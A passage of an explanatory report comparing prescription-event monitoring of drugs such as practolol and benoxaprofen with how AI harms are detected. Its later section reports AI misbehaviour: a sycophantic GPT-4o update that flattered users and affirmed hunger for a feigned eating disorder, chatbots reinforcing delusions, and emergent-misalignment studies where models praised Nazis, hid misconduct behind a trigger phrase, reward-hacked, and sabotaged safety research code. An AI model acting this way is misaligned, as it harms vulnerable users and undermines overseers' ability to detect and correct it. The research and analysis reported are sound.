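The 16-fold fall in drowsiness on cetirizine needs cautious interpretation, though, because the analysis counted nearly all the patients for all six months, and many people with hay fever would have stopped taking the tablets long before that. Including them made the later rate lower than it would have been among people still on treatment. The comparison with loratadine is more reliable because the analysis treated both drugs in the same way.

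Even with the correct denominator, the later months are an imperfect baseline. Patients who react badly to a drug tend to stop taking it, so those who remain are increasingly the ones who tolerate it.

### Where judgement comes in

What PEM can find still depends on whether the patient mentions a complaint, whether the doctor thinks it worth recording, and which term the coder chooses. In the cetirizine data, "drowsiness" and "sedation" were separate entries, with 42 and 12 events in the first month, although the doctors may well have meant the same thing. Both entries stood out anyway, but splitting a rarer problem between two or three terms could leave too few cases under each to attract attention. Broader terms can hide a handful of strange cases among hundreds of ordinary ones.

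Researchers also have to decide how large a difference deserves a closer look. The analysis of cetirizine compared about 50 terms. One of its rules flagged an event if the rate in the first month was at least two and a half to three times the later rate, but the rule did not apply to events with a first-month rate below one per 1,000. With 9,550 patients, it would not flag nine cases of a rare and dangerous disease in the first month. Far fewer than nine would alarm a researcher reading the forms, so it is important that someone reads them and that the unit follows up serious events individually.

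The analysis picked out five events for cetirizine: drowsiness, sedation, dizziness, conjunctivitis and asthma. The first two were known effects. Dizziness might also have been a real effect, although a clinical trial had found it no more common on cetirizine than on a placebo. Conjunctivitis and asthma were probably not effects of the drug. Hay fever inflames the eyes, and people who have it often also have asthma. They go to the doctor when their symptoms are at their worst, receive an antihistamine, and have fewer eye and chest complaints in the following months as the pollen season ends.

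This problem is inherent in studying drugs in ordinary use. Kay (1983), who ran a separate monitoring organisation for the Royal College of General Practitioners, argued that random allocation is inappropriate for such work, so biases are unavoidable and researchers must interpret their observations with great care. Researchers have since modified PEM to try to reduce the problem. *Event Monitoring and Evaluation by Community Pharmacists in Japan* suggests collecting information about patients' health at the start, as a newer form called modified PEM does, and following a comparison group over the same period.

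A researcher who attributes conjunctivitis to hay fever could be wrong in the same way as a doctor who attributed a practolol patient's sore eyes to age. But the researcher can see the rate of conjunctivitis and every other case, and can write to the doctors for details.

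## Would prescription-event monitoring have caught practolol, and what has it caught since?

Prescription-event monitoring studies usually compare the first month of treatment with later months, and that comparison could easily have missed practolol's harm. A study comparing practolol with another beta-blocker might well have found the eye and skin damage, though probably not the peritonitis. These judgments depend largely on how many patients reacted and how soon, and nobody measured either well.

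### Ten thousand patients on practolol

Suppose doctors had returned green forms for 10,000 patients who took practolol for a year. Data from Jachuck and colleagues' clinic suggest that about 10% of patients eventually had skin or eye trouble. Reports to the Committee on Safety of Medicines suggest a much lower figure, so 1% is a reasonable lower limit.

The timing is just as uncertain. Two of the 12 patients Søndergaard and colleagues examined had symptoms within a month, and the rest fell ill after 10 to 26 months. If that was typical, about a sixth of the reactions would have appeared by six months and perhaps a quarter by 12. But Teeling Smith wrote in 1980 that the delay was two to three years in many cases, so perhaps only 5% would have appeared in the first year.

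Some patients would have had a rash or sore eyes whatever drug they took. The last column of this table assumes that 5% of patients have these complaints each year, and that the unit also had forms for 10,000 patients on propranolol. Each group would then have about 500 such complaints a year, and the unit would have had to detect practolol's extra cases on top of these.

| Patients who eventually react | Timing | Extra cases by 6 months | Extra cases by 12 months | Chance of a statistically significant excess at 12 months |
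|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | As in Copenhagen | 167 | 250 | Almost certain |
| 10% | Slower | 25 | 50 | About 1 in 3 |
| 1% | As in Copenhagen | 17 | 25 | About 1 in 8 |
| 1% | Slower | 2 or 3 | 5 | Negligible |

About half of the reports to the committee mentioned eye damage, so the number of eye cases at 12 months could be anywhere from two or three to about 125.

Peritonitis would have been much harder to find. At the average rate in the committee's reports, about one case per 1,300 patient-years, 10,000 patients would have had about eight cases in a year. But that average includes people who had taken practolol for several years. If the rate in the first year was a tenth of the average, the forms would probably have contained one case or none, and a doctor reporting a case might have written only "bowel obstruction".

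Longer follow-up would have helped a great deal. A second form sent at two years could have picked up about 90 of every 100 reactions, if they followed the Copenhagen timing. Even if only 1% of patients reacted, the unit would have compared about 1,090 complaints with 1,000 and had a slightly better than even chance of a significant result.

Someone reading the forms patient by patient might also have noticed more than someone looking only at the totals. Suppose half of the ordinary complaints are rashes and half are sore eyes. About six patients in 10,000 would have both within a year by coincidence. If practolol had harmed only 25 patients by then, but half of them had both problems, the number with both would have tripled to about 18. That is a stronger signal than 525 complaints instead of 500. But it is hard to know which combination to count, because 100 kinds of event make 4,950 possible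 pairs, and some will look unusual by chance.

### Why the first month is a poor baseline

With 500 ordinary complaints a year, the background rate is about 4.2 per 1,000 patient-months. If 10% of patients reacted and a sixth of them did so in the first month, the first-month rate would be about 21 per 1,000, five times the rate in months two to six. PEM's usual comparison would easily have detected that difference. However, the evidence for those early reactions comes from two patients in Copenhagen.

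Comparing the event rate in the first month with the rate in later months cannot reveal a steady risk, however large. If practolol caused 50 extra cases spread evenly over the year, the rate would be about 4.6 per 1,000 in both periods.

The comparison can even be falsely reassuring. People who have just started a heart drug may see their doctors more often, so their doctors have more chances to record a sore eye. If those visits raised the first-month rate to 5 per 1,000, sore eyes would seem to become less common as treatment went on, even though practolol was causing some of them. Researchers could look for a rising rate instead, but the rate could also rise because patients are getting older and their hearts may be getting worse.

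Patients starting propranolol would have been of similar ages and made similar extra visits, so comparing practolol patients with them deals with most of this. Skegg and Doll made that comparison in 1977, when they already knew which complaints to look for.

Teeling Smith thought in 1982 that one year of monitoring "would probably have failed to detect the adverse reactions to practolol". He was discussing a scheme that followed 100,000 patients on each drug, ten times as many as a typical PEM study, and he may have been too pessimistic about it. Even if only 1% of patients reacted, with the timing seen in Copenhagen, a comparison with an equally large group would have had about a 70% chance of finding a significant excess. His judgement is more convincing for an ordinary PEM study with no comparison drug.

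A PEM study would also have taken time. Teeling Smith notes that early use of practolol was fairly limited, so the unit might have needed a year or more to find 10,000 patients, and it would then have waited another year before sending the forms. The results might have arrived in 1973, perhaps a year before the letter that raised the alarm.

### Benoxaprofen

Benoxaprofen, an anti-inflammatory drug for arthritis that went on sale in Britain as Opren in 1980, was an early test of PEM. Patients took it only once a day, and its maker promoted it heavily. Teeling Smith reports that 250,000 people in Britain had taken it by the end of its first year and 500,000 by the middle of 1982. The Committee on Safety of Medicines received 3,500 reports about it. Most described skin reactions to sunlight, which doctors already knew about, but 61 described deaths. The government suspended the drug's licence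 in August 1982.

Benoxaprofen was one of the two drugs in the early PEM exercise that brought in just over 7,000 forms. Inman found three cases of liver damage that benoxaprofen might have caused, where he would have expected two in people of the same ages not taking the drug. When two cases are expected, three or more occur by chance about a third of the time, so this was no basis for a warning.

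The study was far too small to reliably detect the most serious harm, fatal liver failure. Liver failure caused about half of the 61 deaths, or roughly one death for every 16,000 people who took the drug. If half of the forms were for benoxaprofen, they covered about 3,500 patients, and the chance that at least one of them would die of liver failure was only about one in five. For a 95% chance of at least one such death, the unit would have needed about 50,000 forms. A full-sized PEM study of 10,000 patients would probably have missed this harm too.

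A more specific investigation might have caught benoxaprofen's harms. *The Avoidable Scandal*, an essay on medical evidence, argues that astute doctors could have predicted the reactions from the evidence available at the time, and that changing how patients took the drug could have prevented them. In an early study, researchers measured how long benoxaprofen stayed in the blood of 17 healthy men aged 21 to 55, but the deaths from liver damage were among the elderly. The company could have tested how older people cleared the drug before launch, whereas nobody could have designed such a targeted test for practolol.

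### What PEM has been used for

By about 2011 the Southampton unit had completed 109 PEM studies, with a median size of 11,680 patients. The harms they examined included serious heart and circulation problems in men taking drugs for erectile dysfunction, blood clots in women taking the contraceptive pill Yasmin, and severe skin reactions to a newer group of anti-inflammatory drugs. Studies like these can confirm or dispel a suspicion, but that is different from searching for an unsuspected harm like the practolol reaction. For example, doctors had known since the 1960s that contraceptive pills could cause clots, so the Yasmin study measured a harm they already knew to look for.

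Researchers also used PEM to check how well the yellow cards worked. Martin and colleagues found that doctors had sent cards for only 6.5% of the minor reactions already listed in the official product information, compared with 32% of the serious reactions not listed there. Doctors therefore reported new and dangerous reactions more often than the overall figure of 9% suggests. But the doctors in all these cases had suspected the drug, whereas most doctors with a practolol patient had not.

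A persistent weakness of PEM is that doctors return only about half the forms in standard studies. Suppose that 5% of patients have had a rash or sore eyes, and that doctors reply for 60% of those patients but only 50% of the others. The forms will then give a rate of 5.9%. In 10,000 forms, that is about 90 extra complaints that the drug did not cause, more than practolol's real excess at 12 months in three of the four cases in the table. The error cancels out if doctors treat the forms for the comparison drug in the same way, but they may take more trouble over a bad reaction to a new drug than to an old one.

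The unit later developed a version called modified PEM, in which it pays doctors a modest fee and asks more detailed questions, including about the patient's health before treatment. Doctors have returned about 64% of these forms. The unit still asks for all events, but it designs each study around particular questions and sets the number of patients to suit them. This can make a study smaller and cheaper, but also less likely to reveal a rare harm that nobody has asked about.

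### Why single cases still raise so many alarms

For the 18 important reactions that Venning reviewed in 1983, the first alert was almost always an anecdotal report. This is weak evidence against PEM, which had only just begun. The review also covered only reactions that somebody had discovered, so it would omit any kind of harm that case reports tend to miss. Venning wanted clinical trials to record events so that alerts would come earlier.

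More recent evidence is consistent with his main finding, though. Stricker (2018), in *Adverse reaction signal detection methodology in pharmacoepidemiology*, judges that national reporting systems, together with the medical literature, have been the most effective way of identifying new reactions since the 1960s, and gives practolol's peritonitis as one example. *Characteristics of drug safety alerts issued by the Spanish Medicines Agency* examined almost 100 alerts over seven years and found that voluntary reports were the most common basis.

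Case reports can also be wrong. *Validity of anecdotal reports of suspected adverse drug reactions* (Venning, 1982) followed up 47 anecdotal first reports that four leading journals had published in 1963. Twenty-eight had been convincing at the time, for instance because the reaction came back when the patient took the drug again. Researchers had confirmed only seven of the other 19 after 18 years.

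Seven of the 12 unconfirmed reports described a blood disorder in a single patient. Others described common problems, such as hair loss in women on the pill, where one more case proves very little. Another 1963 report correctly linked the pill to heart attacks, but Inman and his colleagues took seven years to verify it, and doctors did not generally accept it until controlled studies confirmed it 13 years after the first report.

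Practolol's eye damage was striking to an eye specialist but could look like a common complaint to a family doctor. A striking case can be convincing almost by itself, so the specialists' letters worked well once they appeared. Counting complaints in general practice could have helped in the four years before the letters, because a common complaint is convincing only when many cases are counted.

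### Should Britain have done more?

Abraham and Davis argue that British regulators failed to build more rigorous and active monitoring even after practolol because such monitoring conflicted with the drug industry's interests. The history of benoxaprofen gives their argument some support. Britain allowed the drug on the market in 1980, before the largest trials had reported, while American regulators did not approve it until April 1982. *The Avoidable Scandal* adds that the Committee on Safety of Medicines refused requests for the papers behind its decision.

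Teeling Smith, by contrast, argued that thorough monitoring would have cost far more than it was worth. He estimated that following 100,000 patients on each of 20 new drugs for three years would cost £420 million a year at 1982 prices. Over 20 years that comes to £8,400 million, or £2,800 million for each of the three drug disasters that, by his count, such a scheme would have caught sooner in the previous 20 years. With benoxaprofen, he reckoned that the scheme would have raised the alarm after ten deaths instead of 61, saving 51 lives at about £55 million each. Following patients for only one year would cut the cost per life saved to £18 million. He noted that £55 million could almost double the health service's annual spending on kidney transplants and dialysis.

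The calculation leaves out everyone whom a drug injured but did not kill. These were the great majority of the people practolol harmed. About 1,300 people accepted compensation for lasting harm, while the committee had received reports of 40 deaths by 1981. The scheme was also unusually large. At the same price of about £70 per patient per year, following 10,000 patients on each of 20 drugs for two years would have cost £28 million a year, a fifteenth of the scheme's cost. A programme of that size might have found practolol's eye damage, but it would still have been too small to detect benoxaprofen's liver deaths.

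Ministers' other objection, that bigger trials would delay useful drugs, does not apply to monitoring after a drug is on sale. A false alarm at that stage can still deprive patients of a medicine they value. After benoxaprofen's suspension, two patients wrote to *The Times* that people should be free to accept the risk.

It is hard to say whether cost or the industry's influence mattered more, partly because Teeling Smith made the case about cost while working at the industry's own research office. His figures are a good argument against following 100,000 people on every new drug, but a much weaker one against a scheme of PEM's size with longer follow-up and a comparison group.

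### From green forms to health records

Simple PEM has now largely fallen out of use. Japan launched its own version in 1997 and suspended it in 2004, according to *Event Monitoring and Evaluation by Community Pharmacists in Japan*. The Drug Safety Research Unit in Southampton has replaced the original method with modified PEM and added event monitoring in hospitals, as *Director of the Drug Safety Research Unit to step down next year* (2024) reports. The European Medicines Agency's catalogue entry, *Drug Safety Research Unit (DSRU)* (2021, updated January 2026), also lists patient registries and studies of electronic health records.

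Those records remove two of PEM's main limits, since nobody has to return a form and follow-up can continue beyond six or 12 months. HDR UK's *Clinical Practice Research Datalink* describes a British collection of family doctors' records covering 65 million past and present patients. About 19 million are currently registered, roughly 28% of the population.

If a collection of that relative size had existed in the 1970s, it would have held about 70,000 of practolol's 250,000 patient-years. Even one reaction per 100 patient-years would have added about 700 rashes and eye complaints to some 3,500 ordinary ones, a clear excess compared with patients on other beta-blockers. There would also have been about 55 cases of peritonitis, though many might have been recorded under other names. But someone would still have had to compare eye complaints between the drugs.

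Researchers often use health records to check a suspicion that came from somewhere else. Sheikh gives the example of varenicline, a drug that helps people stop smoking, in *Towards next-generation pharmacovigilance capabilities for the UK*, a January 2026 article for the British medicines regulator. Small studies had suggested that varenicline harmed the heart and mental health, and American regulators had put their strongest warning on it. Sheikh and his colleagues compared it with other stop-smoking drugs in a large set of British records and did not find the extra risks.

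Sheikh writes that Britain's monitoring "remains largely passive", more than 60 years after the first yellow cards. He wants an "always on" system that covers the whole population and runs the most common analyses automatically. Most of the analyses he lists are targeted, such as measuring how often known reactions occur and following up yellow card reports.

*Medicines prescribed in pregnancy* describes a planned study of English health records that comes closer to an open-ended search. The researchers will look for links between medicines taken in pregnancy and harm to the mother or baby, using statistical methods designed to pick out unusual patterns. They will then weigh the results against existing research and the views of experts and patients, and choose three drugs to study in detail.

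## Which AI harms have appeared outside the categories developers were testing for?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which make the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, test powerful new models before releasing them. A model is the trained program that writes a chatbot's replies, and the companies test it for a short list of catastrophic dangers, such as help with making biological weapons. Three problems that drew attention in 2025 fell largely outside that list. One version of ChatGPT flattered users so heavily that OpenAI withdrew it. Some people developed delusions during long conversations with chatbots. Researchers also found that training a model to do one narrow thing badly could make it behave badly in general.

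Researchers had measured flattery years earlier and a psychiatrist had predicted the delusions, but OpenAI had no release test for either. Of these harms, only the effect of narrow training seems to have surprised nearly everyone, as practolol's syndrome did.

### What the companies test for

OpenAI's main list of harm categories is in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which it applies before major releases. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that a new version was coming. OpenAI was still using the old version in September when, according to its *Path to Astra*, a model called Astra became the first to reach the company's highest danger level for cyberattacks.

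In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet new laws in California and the European Union. When announcing it, OpenAI (2026) said the older framework was still the foundation of its approach. The other two companies each have one main document. Anthropic's is the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in a version that took effect in July, and Google's is the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April.

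| Company | Document | Assessed risk domains |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that speeds up its own improvement |
| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; loss of human control |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | Known kinds of chemical and biological weapons; new kinds of these weapons; sabotage by AI in high-stakes settings; AI that automates research |
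| Google | Frontier Safety Framework | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; AI research and models that act against their developers' intentions |

OpenAI puts a harm on its main list only if it meets five criteria. Someone must be able to trace how a model would lead to the harm, and there must be a way to measure how close a model is to causing it. The harm must be severe, meaning death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. People must not have been able to cause it with the tools of 2021. It must also take effect immediately or be impossible to remedy.

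Google similarly identifies the "main foreseeable paths" to severe harm and then works out which abilities a model would need to follow them. Anthropic describes its four thresholds as a minimum and promises to explain in regular risk reports how it chooses which catastrophic risks to assess.

Practolol would not have qualified for a list like this in 1969, because nobody could have traced a path from a heart drug to the eyes or measured how close the drug was to damaging them. It also did too little harm. The severe risks in OpenAI's newer framework include a single incident that kills more than 50 people or does $1 billion of damage. By 1981 the Committee on Safety of Medicines had received reports of 40 deaths linked to practolol, which had occurred one at a time over several years.

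A short list lets a company test each danger thoroughly, and a measurable limit makes it harder to approve a dangerous model. OpenAI argues that its high threshold keeps attention on the worst risks. But such a list can only include dangers that somebody has already thought of, so the tests based on it are targeted tests.

Developers do revise their lists. On 15 April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its main list because it did not fit the five criteria. The company said it would address persuasion through its usage rules and by investigating misuse. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reports that five months later Google added "harmful manipulation" and developed new tests for it with human participants. OpenAI's 2026 framework also covers manipulation, but the company calls its approach exploratory and prefers to monitor for the problem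 after release.

Under manipulation, Google is concerned about people who misuse a persuasive model to change others' beliefs on a large scale, and OpenAI's examples are influence operations and election interference. Neither company is referring to flattery or delusions, though these sound similar. In general, the frameworks deal with malicious users and models that escape human control. A person who becomes ill after months of friendly conversation with a chatbot does not fit easily into either category.

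The companies also test for harms that are not on these lists. Anthropic has separate policies for lesser harms, and OpenAI checks how its models answer questions about suicide and health.

### The update that flattered its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The chatbot had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic, telling people what they wanted to hear. Besides complimenting users, it endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an example from Bloomberg, in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations about hunger pangs. ChatGPT supplied them, including "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger".

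Users complained within days. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the instructions the model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. In one stage of training, automatic systems score the model's replies, and high-scoring kinds of reply become more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often prefer replies that agree with them, so the new score probably rewarded flattery and weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting it. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and more recent data. Each change had looked like an improvement when OpenAI tested it separately.

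Sycophancy was already a known risk. Perez and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, told models an imaginary user's opinions and then asked the models for theirs. The largest models matched the user's view in more than 90% of answers to philosophy questions. Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found the same tendency in five leading chatbots. They also found that people sometimes preferred a well-written flattering answer to a correct one, which suggested that a thumbs-up score could reward flattery. OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged sycophancy, and its staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o "for a while".

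OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. The company had a large set of automatic tests for personality and for skills such as mathematics and coding. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots and how models mirror their users, but that work was not yet part of the release process.

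Experienced staff also spent time talking to each new model, which OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check". This resembled an open-ended search, and some testers did report that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. However, they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not name sycophancy as the problem.

Against this, OpenAI had a trial in which a small number of users received the new version and seemed to like it. The company went ahead, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

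OpenAI's trial was a controlled comparison of the kind Skegg and Doll wanted for drugs, and it could draw on millions of users. Its weakness was its choice of measures, which were thumbs up and down, preferences between pairs of replies, and how people used the chatbot. The large trial of practolol after heart attacks had a similar weakness, but OpenAI's was worse because flattery improves the scores the company used to measure success, whereas sore eyes did not make patients rate practolol more highly.

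Nearly everything known about these checks comes from OpenAI. Its account is plausible because it is unflattering to the company, but it leaves out how many testers had doubts and how strongly they objected. Those details affect how serious the mistake was, because ten uneasy testers out of 50 would be harder to overrule than one.

Even by OpenAI's account, this was a failure to test for a known risk. ICI, by contrast, had no published studies of practolol's effect on the eyes before launch and no staff who felt that something was wrong. Users could also see the flattery in a single reply and discuss it online the same day, so OpenAI withdrew the update in under a week, whereas practolol stayed in general use for five years.

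OpenAI said afterwards that it would add sycophancy tests to its release checks and block a release over a model's behaviour even if its metrics were good. It also said that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice far more than a year earlier, and that this use had not been a main focus of its safety work.

### Delusions and long conversations

The Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard raised the possibility of chatbot-related delusions in a 2023 editorial titled *Will Generative Artificial Intelligence Chatbots Generate Delusions in Individuals Prone to Psychosis?* Psychosis is a state in which a person loses touch with reality, for example by becoming convinced that strangers are sending them coded messages. Østergaard argued that a chatbot feels like a person although the user knows it is a machine, and that this contradiction might feed delusions in people already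 prone to them. Nobody outside the companies really understands how the replies come about, which leaves plenty of room for suspicion. He had no actual cases and gave invented examples, such as a user who believes that a foreign intelligence agency controls the chatbot.

Cases began to reach the public in the spring of 2025, mainly through relatives and journalists. Miles Klee in *Rolling Stone* in May, and Kashmir Hill in the *New York Times* in June, described people who had come to believe that ChatGPT was revealing cosmic secrets to them or had chosen them for a mission. That summer, Østergaard wrote that users, worried families and reporters had been sending him similar stories.

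Doctors then published more detailed reports. *"You're Not Crazy"* (Pierre and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe she was communicating with her dead brother through a chatbot. She had slept very little and was taking a prescribed stimulant. Her doctors read the conversations and found that the chatbot had encouraged her beliefs and assured her that she was not crazy. She recovered in hospital on antipsychotics. Her psychosis returned three months later, after she had stopped the antipsychotics, restarted the stimulant and continued to use chatbots heavily.

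This looks a little like the rechallenge tests of practolol in Copenhagen, but the Danish doctors had changed only one thing. Here at least three things had changed, and any of them might have caused the relapse. The conversations are better evidence than the timing because they show that the chatbot reinforced the delusion, although they cannot show whether she would have become ill without the chatbot.

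Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard (2026) searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in Denmark for mentions of chatbots. They found 38 patients whose chatbot use seemed to have had harmful consequences, most often by making delusions worse. That is fewer than one in 1,000, but the true number could be much higher because nobody had asked staff to record chatbot use. Psychiatrists in 2024 had little reason to ask patients with delusions about ChatGPT, just as family doctors in 1972 had little reason to connect sore eyes with practolol.

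OpenAI knows the total number of users, which these doctors did not. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, published in October 2025, estimates the share of users who showed signs of each of three problems in a given week. The last column converts those shares into numbers of people, based on the about 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had by then.

| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Approximate users per week |
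|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

These figures count people whose messages contained signs of a problem, whatever its cause. The World Health Organization estimates that roughly one person in 300 has schizophrenia, so a service with 800 million users would be expected to have more than two million users with that illness alone. The 560,000 could include false alarms, as well as many people who were already ill when they started using ChatGPT.

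The yearly total is also uncertain because the same people may appear in more than one week. It could be anywhere from about 560,000, if the same people appear every week, to about 29 million, if the people are different each week. OpenAI did not publish enough to narrow this range.

The numbers have no comparison group, so they don't show whether psychosis is more common, or lasts longer, in people who use chatbots heavily than in similar people who do not. If ChatGPT had caused or seriously worsened the illness in even 1% of those 560,000 people, that would be 5,600 people, enough to reach the "thousands" of grave injuries in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. This harm would probably still not get onto the company's main list, because psychosis existed long before AI and doctors can often treat it.

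OpenAI's account of its release checks in May 2025 mentions questions about suicide and health, but not delusions. In October the company said it would add emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental-health emergencies to its standard tests for new models. These additions came after the press reports and more than two years after Østergaard's editorial.

A test of one question and one reply might have missed the problem anyway. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and could become less reliable in longer ones. The people in the press reports had often talked to ChatGPT for weeks. A model could reply sensibly to a strange belief on the first day and help elaborate it by the twentieth, much as a patient could finish a 12-week trial of practolol with healthy eyes and develop the syndrome later.

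### What the states allege

According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts on 14 October 2026. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violent attacks. Florida had sued in June and British Columbia in September, and private parties had already filed dozens of suits.

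The states accuse OpenAI of hurting children and deceiving adults. They are relying on consumer protection laws, according to AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026). The suits came after a large settlement by Meta over children's safety on social media, according to Levy's *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (2026).

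OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders, that many other AI products lack. It added that no system can be perfect and that any new rules should apply to the whole industry. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) also reports that the company promised to keep improving the model.

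The suits are allegations, and counting them is even less useful than counting yellow cards for estimating how often a harm occurs. They do bear on whether anyone could have foreseen the harm. ICI had no warning of what practolol would do, whereas the states argue that OpenAI chose to make its product agreeable to keep people using it. If the states can show that the company knew what this might do to vulnerable users, it will be hard to call the delusions unforeseeable.

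### Emergent misalignment

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 coding examples. In each one, a user asked for help with a program and the reply contained an undisclosed security flaw. The examples had nothing to do with ethics, politics or people.

The team then asked the retrained model ordinary questions, such as what it would wish for or what to do when bored. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were what the researchers called misaligned. It recommended dangerous activities, praised Nazi leaders and argued that AI should enslave humanity. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to these questions. On a larger set of questions that the team had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%, which is probably a better guide to the model's general behavior.

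Training on secure code did not have this effect, so extra training in programming was not enough to produce it. Training on the same flawed code did not have it either when the user had asked for such code, for example for a security class. The flawed code seems to have mattered because, without such a request, it was the kind of code a malicious or careless assistant would write.

In another version of the experiment, the researchers trained a model to write insecure code only when a trigger phrase appeared in the request. The model then gave misaligned answers when the phrase was present and almost none when it was absent, so a tester who did not know the phrase would have concluded that the model was fine.

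The team came across the effect while studying whether models can describe habits they picked up in training. Before publishing, it gave other AI researchers a list of possible experimental results and asked how surprising each would be. The list included the real results, which the researchers rated as highly surprising. Few harms come with such direct evidence of what experts expected. This evidence is better than old warnings found afterwards, because a search for them will nearly always turn up something.

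Qi and colleagues (2023) had already shown that extra training, even on harmless material, can weaken a model's refusal to help with dangerous requests. But Betley and colleagues found that their model, trained on insecure code, behaved differently from one trained to comply with harmful requests. It still refused many such requests, but it volunteered hostile opinions.

Later work came closer to how companies train models. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then let it learn to cheat on tasks the company had used in its own training. The documents make the experiment somewhat artificial. Once the model had learned to cheat, it began to misbehave in other ways. When asked to work on code for a safety research project, it tried to sabotage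 the work about 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in conversation, but it still sometimes misbehaved when carrying out tasks. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting largely prevented the other misbehaviour.

In January 2026 Betley and colleagues published an extended study in *Nature*. They found the effect in several models, with misaligned answers in as many as half of cases. It also appeared in models that had not yet been trained to be helpful assistants, which means this training does not cause the vulnerability.

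In one respect, this harm belongs to an assessed risk domain. All three companies are concerned about models that act against their developers' intentions, and Anthropic's policy refers to AI that someone has "deliberately or inadvertently" given dangerous goals. But nobody had expected that a few thousand examples of bad code could make a model act this way. Similarly, sore eyes and rashes were familiar complaints, but it was a surprise that practolol, a heart drug, could cause them.

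Whether a company's tests would catch the effect depends on what they measure. OpenAI's levels for loss of control mainly describe abilities, such as how long a model can work alone and how well it can evade monitoring. Training on insecure code changed GPT-4o's inclinations, not its abilities, so a test of ability could easily show no difference. Anthropic and Google also look at models' inclinations, which gives them a better chance of catching the effect. In the original experiment, eight simple questions revealed the problem, unless the model misbehaved only in response to a trigger phrase.

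The comparison with practolol has limits. Researchers deliberately produced this effect in models they had trained for the purpose, and nobody had to be injured for them to discover it. They could repeat the experiment within days, change one factor at a time and find ways to prevent the effect. Practolol researchers never found an animal that developed the syndrome.

### Harms nobody imagined and harms nobody tested for

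Published studies had already named flattery as a problem and provided ways to measure it, so OpenAI could have run those tests on the new model before releasing it. This case looks very much like an omission, whereas nobody before 1974 had what they needed for a targeted test of practolol's harm.

OpenAI has a better defence on delusions. Østergaard's warning was a hypothesis with no cases to support it, and by 2023 people had predicted a great many harms from chatbots. A company cannot test for all of them, and most of the predictions will turn out to be wrong. Researchers never confirmed most of the weaker drug reports that Venning followed up, even though those reports described real patients.

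But the effort a test takes matters as well as the strength of the warning, and this test would have taken little. A tester could write messages from an imaginary user with increasingly strange beliefs and see whether the chatbot agreed. In August 2025, a few months after the first press reports, the developer Sam Paech released a test of this kind called Spiral-Bench, which required no clinic, patients or understanding of how psychosis works. One model plays a suggestible user for 20 turns of conversation, and another grades the chatbot's replies.

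Such a test shows only whether a chatbot encourages delusions, not whether real people become ill, how many do, or whether they would have become ill anyway. Answering those questions requires following users over time. Like the harm from practolol, the delusions seem to build up slowly and affect a small share of users, and they look like an illness doctors already know. Relatives, journalists and psychiatrists each saw a few cases, while OpenAI had the conversations but was not yet counting signs of illness in them.

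Delusions were therefore a known risk that OpenAI failed to test for, and they went unnoticed for some of the same reasons as practolol's harm. Emergent misalignment is the only one of the three that experts failed to foresee and the only one without known victims. Practolol was so damaging because it injured thousands of people in a way nobody had imagined, and none of the three AI harms did both.

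Three cases are far too few to show that AI harms are usually foreseeable. They are also a biased sample, because they include only problems that somebody has recognised. A harm that nobody had imagined would take longer to recognise, and doctors or users would probably attribute it to something familiar at first. In 1972, a list of practolol's known harms would have included slow pulses and tight airways but not dry eyes, although some patients already had them.

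## What would event monitoring look like for AI systems?

Event monitoring for an AI system would follow a known group of users and record what happened to them, whether or not anyone blamed the model. No AI developer seems to run full event monitoring. Developers have several parts of it, and some of these are better than anything the Southampton unit had for drugs. But developers know little about what happens to users after a conversation ends, and they rarely follow the same people for long.

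### What developers already have

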